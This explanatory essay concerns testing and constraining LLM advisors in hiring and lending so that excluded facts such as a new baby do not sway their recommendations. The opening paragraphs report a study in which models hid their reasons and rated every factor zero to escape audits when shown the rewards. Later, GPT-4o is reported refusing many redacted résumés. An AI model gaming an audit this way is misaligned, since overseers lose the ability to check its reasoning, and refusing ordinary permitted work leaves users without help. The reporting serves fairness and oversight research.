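When the researchers showed the models the expected rewards, the models overwhelmingly rated every factor zero under this rule. They switched to honest ratings when the auditor picked factors without regard to the ratings. When the researchers didn't spell out the rewards, the models adapted much less, so today's advisors probably aren't hiding their reasons in order to avoid audits.

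In any case, the remedy uses only a small share of the auditor's checks. In the researchers' calculations, a perfectly self-interested model hid 37% of the factors when checks followed its ratings. When the auditor spread a tenth of the checks evenly over all the factors, whatever their ratings, about 98% of the ratings were honest. For the freight company, this means occasionally testing whether the baby affects the advice, even if the advisor never mentions it.

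## Making an exclusion hold in use

Suppose the freight company tests its advisor and finds that mentioning a baby lowers an applicant's chances. It can remove the mention from the file, tell the model to ignore it, make the model score the applicant on fixed criteria first, or change the model itself. None of these works every time, so the company has to test the advisor again afterwards.

### Withholding the fact

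An advisor can't weigh a fact that nothing in the prompt reveals. Companies usually withhold facts by running each file through a separate program that replaces names and other personal details before the file goes to the model.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format. Five models scored each candidate from 1 to 10 under 12 male and 12 female names. Female names raised the overall score by an average of 0.16 points. When a program replaced every name with a placeholder, nearly all of that difference disappeared.

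This was bound to happen, because the male and female versions were identical without the names. The program caught every name, but GPT-4o refused to evaluate 42% of the redacted files, apparently because the placeholder triggered its safety filter. A plainer label such as "Applicant 14" might avoid this, though a company would have to test it.

Real files also contain clues that a name filter misses. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added a line to anonymized résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni network of either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory). Mistral Small 24B recommended interviews 7.6 percentage points more often for candidates from the historically Black colleges. The colleges may differ in prestige too, so race isn't the only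 possible explanation.

Deleting the sentence about the baby from the dispatcher's file would still leave her request to work closer to home, and perhaps a recent break in her employment.

### Why controlling inputs doesn't control outcomes

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the freight company, and 100 of them have infants. The advisor used to deduct two points from anyone who mentioned a baby, so the company removed all mention of babies. The advisor now deducts two points from anyone who asks for a shorter commute. Sixty of the 100 parents ask for one, as do 90 of the other 900 applicants.

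The parents now lose an average of 1.2 points and the others lose 0.2. Removing the information about the baby has halved the gap from two points to one, but 90 people without infants are worse off than before. Clues are also stronger in combination. Of the 150 people who asked for a shorter commute, 60 (40%) have infants. If 45 of those parents and only five of the other 90 people have also taken a recent three-month break from work, then 90% of the people with both clues are parents.

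In *The Input Fallacy* (2022), the legal scholar Talia Gillis calls it a fallacy to expect fair results from controlling what goes into an algorithm. She built a hypothetical lender from real Boston mortgage applications and simulated defaults. She hid each applicant's marital status, then predicted it from the rest of the application. The prediction scored 0.90 on the measure that Netzer and colleagues used for loan defaults, where guessing scores 0.5. Predicting whether an applicant was older than the local median scored 0.84. When she removed race and the ten variables most closely correlated with it from the lender's data, the gap in predicted risk between white and non-white borrowers narrowed but did not disappear.

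Withholding a characteristic from a model can even widen a gap. In another of Gillis's examples, ability is equally common in every racial group and helps people repay loans, but discrimination keeps many able minority students out of college. A model without data on race treats a missing degree the same way for everyone, so it overestimates the risk of lending to those students. A model given their race could correct for this, though the law probably wouldn't let a lender use race that way.

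Gillis concludes that regulators should test what algorithms do to different groups of borrowers. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* argues instead that a lender or employer can check each input with a statistical test. As Gillis describes it, the test splits an input into a part that predicts the outcome and a remainder, and the input fails if the remainder correlates with a protected characteristic. She objects that even the ordinary inputs lenders use would probably fail.

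Her argument applies most directly to models trained on repayment records, because these models become more accurate by reconstructing whatever the lender has hidden. A general-purpose language model that reads one file isn't trained to predict repayment, although it may still have learned to associate a short commute with motherhood. Withholding mention of the baby is still worthwhile because it removes the most direct influence and takes little effort, but the company can't assume that it removes every influence.

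### What a blanked file loses

Withholding information from the advisor can also remove facts that ought to count. Suppose a blind applicant uses a screen reader, and the company gives him 60 minutes for a scheduling exercise that others must finish in 45. He finishes in 58. A filter that deletes all health information would remove the reason for his extra time but keep his finishing time, so the advisor would conclude that he had missed the 45-minute limit.

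The same filter would make it look as if the credit union's borrower missed two payments for no reason, and it would remove the main mitigating fact from the timesheet case. An unexplained gap in a résumé creates a similar problem, because an advisor may guess that the applicant was fired when she was actually nursing her mother.

The remedy is to replace the sensitive sentence with only the part that bears on the decision. The blind applicant's file could read "finished within the time allowed". If the borrower has supplied evidence, his file could read "both missed payments coincided with a large family expense, which has ended". A person who isn't making the decision should write or at least check these replacements.

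Employment gaps are harder to handle because a note saying "the company has accepted the explanation for this gap" protects the applicant from a bad guess about the reason but also hints at illness or caregiving. The company could describe every gap in the same words unless the reason bears on the job, then test whether the note itself changes the advice.

### Telling the model to disregard it

An instruction is cheaper than a filter and leaves the file intact. In simple tests, it has often seemed to be enough.

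Karvonen and Marks tested whether that success would hold up in a more realistic hiring task. They gave models 111 real résumés from information technology workers, changing only the names and pronouns. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The first was a short reminder that discrimination is illegal. The second, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, forbade both favoring and penalizing disadvantaged groups and warned of legal consequences. The third told the model to check for hidden assumptions, and the fourth was a long statement of fair hiring principles.

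With only a résumé and a basic task, four open models showed average racial gaps of about two percentage points or less. The researchers then added the name of a real employer, Meta, along with the job locations and text about company culture from its careers page. Mistral Small's gap rose from about 2 points to 11.6 in favor of Black candidates. Gemma-3 12B, which had slightly favored white candidates, now favored Black ones by 10.3 points. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Black candidates by 6.6 to 8.9 points. These averages are calculated from the published results for each instruction. Women also had an advantage over men, though usually a smaller one.

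The researchers suspected that Meta's language about diversity caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. Asking the commercial models to reason briefly before answering mostly removed the racial gap, although GPT-4o still favored Black candidates by 3.9 points. The gaps grew again when the researchers stated in the prompt that only about the top 10% of applicants should get interviews. They found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning they searched.

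No instruction was reliably the best. The instruction from Tamkin and colleagues left Mistral Small with a gap of 4.1 points, compared with 13 to 15 points with the other three instructions. With the same instruction, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 10.8 points, one of its largest.

Part of the change probably comes from there being more close calls in the realistic version, since Mistral Small recommended interviews for 40% of candidates there and 87% in the simple version. The realistic result is no less worrying for that, because real employers reject most applicants. Every prompt contained an instruction, so the experiment can't show how much worse the models would have been without one.

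The Japanese study did test models both with and without an instruction to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage for female names was 0.14 points with the instruction and 0.16 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. Hoffstedde and colleagues tried only one wording, so a different one might work better.

Models also have trouble disregarding earlier opinions. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one version, the prompt described the text as a revision and included a low earlier score that the researchers had picked at random. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores on average with this prompt. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it scored at 4 or above fell by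 22 percentage points.

The researchers then told GPT-4.1 that the earlier score "MUST NOT influence your judgment". On the one summary they used for this test, the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.46 points with the warning and 0.43 without it. The same kind of warning worked much better when GPT-4.1 checked whether marketing messages broke the rules. Seeing an earlier wrong label reduced accuracy from 76% to 68% without the warning, but with the warning accuracy was 74% whether or not the model saw the label.

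An employer should delete a score such as "previous reviewer: 2 out of 5" from a file rather than rely on a warning to ignore it, unless the advisor ought to consider the earlier review.

Warnings can also make a model too suspicious. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, had four models check whether answers cited technical standards that had since been replaced. From the texts alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the prompt also included a record wrongly listing those standards as still in force, it caught only one of them. After a warning that the record was incomplete, three of the four models caught most of the citations the record had made them miss, but the models also raised more false alarms about correct answers.

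A personnel system could mislead an advisor in the same way. If a field still reads "no adjustment requested" because nobody updated it, the advisor may overlook a letter in the same file requesting one.

### Scoring fixed criteria first

A company can also limit the advisor to a short list of criteria. For the dispatcher's job, these might be relevant experience, performance on the scheduling exercise and availability for one weekend in four. The advisor scores the candidate on each criterion, quotes the evidence for each score, and only then makes a recommendation.

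The idea is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. When Kapetanovic and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to analyze the summary criterion by criterion, the earlier score's effect grew from 0.43 to 0.63 points. The model still had the earlier score in its input while it analyzed each criterion, which may be why the extra steps didn't help.

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) removed personal details from the résumés in about 10,000 real applications, gave nine language models six criteria, and told them in capital letters not to judge candidates on protected attributes. For each model, they calculated the share of each racial group that scored at least the median, then divided the lowest share by the highest. A ratio of 1 means equal shares, and US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The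 models' ratios ranged from 0.64 to 0.81.

Those ratios don't prove that the language models used race, because the groups may have differed in experience or in the jobs they applied for. A hiring model developed by the company Eightfold had a ratio of 0.96 on the same applications and predicted success better, which suggests that the language models' gaps weren't inevitable. But the researchers who made the comparison work for Eightfold.

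A criterion such as "commitment" or "fit" can also lead the model to consider the baby again, as evidence of how well the person meets that criterion. In the Japanese study, female names raised scores for cultural fit by 0.14 points, nearly as much as they raised overall scores.

Fixed criteria would probably work better if the company separated the steps. It could show the model only the scheduling exercise when asking for a score on it, and only the employment history when asking about experience. Ordinary software could then add up the scores using weights the company chose in advance. None of these steps would involve the baby. This design still needs testing, and it could miss facts that only make sense together, such as a slow time on the exercise and an approved adjustment.

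### Changing the model's internal representation

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove information about race and gender from the model's internal representations. At each layer, or stage of computation, a language model represents every token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. Researchers have found that a concept often corresponds to a particular direction among these vectors. If so, they can remove the variation along that direction without changing the rest of each vector.

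Their method works as follows for race:

1. Run the model on short texts that signal a white or a Black person, and average the vectors for each group at each layer. Call the averages *r*₁ and *r*₂.
2. Subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each number normally varies, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, *u*.
3. Find the midpoint between the two groups along that direction: *b* = ½(*r*₁·*u* + *r*₂·*u*).
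4. When the model processes a real file, move every token's vector, *v*, to that midpoint: *v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*.

For example, if the two groups average 2 and 6 along the direction, the midpoint is 4, and tokens at 1 and 5.5 both move to 4. The researchers do the same for gender.

They found the directions with invented scenarios about decisions such as hiring and credit, then applied the edit to the résumés in the realistic task. The table gives averages over the four instructions. A negative gap means white candidates were favored.

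| Model | Gap favoring Black candidates, before and after, in points | Share of all candidates recommended, before and after | Change on a general knowledge test, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 → −0.5 | 79.6% → 79.3% | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 → 0.2 | 53.5% → 67.0% | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 → 0.5 | 83.1% → 86.7% | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 → −0.6 | 39.7% → 32.9% | −0.1 |

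The edit also reduced the gaps between the colleges, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the race direction. Averaged over the instructions, no remaining gap exceeded 2.5 points. Some individual combinations of model and instruction had larger gaps, up to 5.4 points in favor of women.

Besides equalizing the groups, the method changed how many candidates the models recommended. Karvonen and Marks attribute this change mainly to correcting bias. That explanation fits Mistral Small, where the rate for Black candidates fell to roughly the rate for white ones. But Gemma-3 12B recommended more candidates from both groups, so the edit also lowered its standard. An employer using the edit would have to reset the standard.

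The freight company probably can't use this method on a commercial model, because it requires access to the model's internal numbers, which most vendors of leading models don't provide. With an open model, the company could look for a direction that represents having a baby, but nobody knows whether the edit would work as well as it does for race. Flattening a direction for disability would be risky because the advisor might then fail to understand a request for an adjustment.

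### Comparing pairs before release

Finally, the company should run counterfactual pairs through the complete system, including the filter, the instructions, the job advertisement and any text about the company. The exact prompt matters because, in Karvonen and Marks's results, a page about company culture was enough to bring back a gap. The company should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

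Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, offer a way to check for both kinds of error at once. They have a language model write a résumé that meets the requirements of a job description. They then make a weaker version by removing required qualifications and a stronger one by adding preferred ones. Another version keeps the same qualifications but changes the wording and the signals of race or gender.

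If one candidate has every relevant qualification another has and at least one more, the advisor should choose the first. If their relevant qualifications are the same, it should say they are equal. If it must choose anyway, it should pick candidates from each group about half the time.

Claude Sonnet 4 chose the stronger candidate in 96% of the pairs, and many of the other models did worse. Models also often picked one of two equal candidates when they could have picked neither. The method only works for clear comparisons, because it can't determine whether six years' experience is worth more than a better scheduling exercise.

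For the freight company, the equal pairs would differ in whether the person has a baby, and the unequal pairs would differ in weekend availability or experience. The company should also include pairs in which an approved adjustment explains why someone was slow on an exercise. An advisor that fails these adjustment pairs isn't ready, even if it passes the ones about the baby.

Once the advisor is in use, the company can also run each real application with and without the excluded fact and send the case to a person if the recommendations differ. This doubles the cost of running the model, and some differences will be due to chance, but it catches problems in the applications being decided.

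### What to tell the manager

A manager may bring up an excluded consideration after the company has removed it from the file. Suppose he has met the dispatcher and asks the advisor whether someone with a new baby will be committed to the job. A good reply would be short:

> You mentioned that she has a new baby. I'm leaving that out of my recommendation because it doesn't show whether she can do this job, and assuming that mothers are less committed can lead to unlawful sex discrimination. The job requires one weekend in four, so I suggest asking every applicant whether they can work those shifts. Based on her six years' experience and her scheduling exercise, I recommend an interview.

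The reply mentions the baby, so the manager knows which consideration the advisor has set aside. It gives a reason he can check and replaces his question with one he is allowed to ask. It also helps with the decision, which a bare refusal would not.

The model may not be able to leave the baby out of its recommendation as promised. The safest arrangement is to produce the recommendation from a file that doesn't mention the baby, store it, and then have the model write its reply around the stored recommendation. If the company can't do that, it should at least test whether the manager's question changes the recommendation.

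If the manager insists that the advisor consider the baby, the advisor should decline again in one sentence and offer to compare the applicants on the stated criteria.

The advisor shouldn't give the same reply in every case that involves a family. If a manager is deciding how to discipline the employee whose father was dying, the advisor should say that the father's illness may lower the penalty and which dates the manager needs to confirm.

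### What the developers' own rules say

A company that buys a general-purpose model also gets the developer's rules. OpenAI publishes its rules in the *Model Spec* (2025), which outlines how it intends its models to behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it wants models to follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. It doesn't want models to decide which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society.

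An earlier version of the Spec had a rule headed "Uphold fairness", which thezvi includes in the outline in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The version dated October 27, 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced, set three goals: to deploy models that empower developers and users, prevent serious harm to users or others, and protect the company from legal and reputational harm. Under those goals, a model could have refused to penalize the dispatcher because doing so would harm her, or because unlawful discrimination could get OpenAI into legal trouble.

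Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on the model's ethical judgment. It lists fairness among many values for Claude to weigh. Under it, Claude should treat a business's instructions much as an employee would treat those of a reasonably trusted manager, and follow unusual ones if there is plausibly a legitimate reason for them. By default, Claude should refuse to help a business discriminate illegally against the people using its product. In hiring, however, the user is the hiring manager and the applicant is a third party, whose protection depends on Claude's more general duty to avoid harming others.

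Both approaches give considerable weight to what the customer asks for, so a freight company can exclude family circumstances by putting the rule in standing instructions that managers can't edit. That weight helps less if the company has said nothing and a manager asks the advisor to prefer applicants without babies. Either developer's model has good grounds to decline if the law clearly forbids this. But if a rule would reject mothers and fathers alike and no statute forbids it, the company shouldn't expect the developer to have decided for it whether to exclude family circumstances.

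### The person who receives the advice

Many companies count on a human to catch a bad recommendation. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how well that works. They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The résumés were equal in quality, but names and memberships suggested that the candidates were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Participants worked either alone or with recommendations presented as coming from an AI. The researchers simulated these recommendations, which let them control how strongly the recommendations favored one race.

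People chose candidates of each race at equal rates when they worked alone or received unbiased recommendations. When the recommendations favored one group, people favored it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some participants followed biased recommendations even though they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

The participants were not filling real jobs, and a manager who will have to work with the new dispatcher may take more care than they did. The candidates were also equally good, so participants had little reason to overrule the AI. But an excluded consideration does the most damage in close cases, and a manager who sees only one recommendation cannot know that it would have been different if the AI had not considered the baby.

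Taking a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before they started made participants up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who didn't fit the usual stereotypes. That improvement is modest, and a manager who took the test still wouldn't know which recommendations are biased.

It would be better for the manager to score the applicants on the stated criteria before seeing the advisor's recommendation. If the manager then changes a score, the system can prompt them to enter the fact that justified the change. The company would then have a record of how often managers move their scores toward the advisor's recommendation and why, and could check those reasons against its list of excluded facts.
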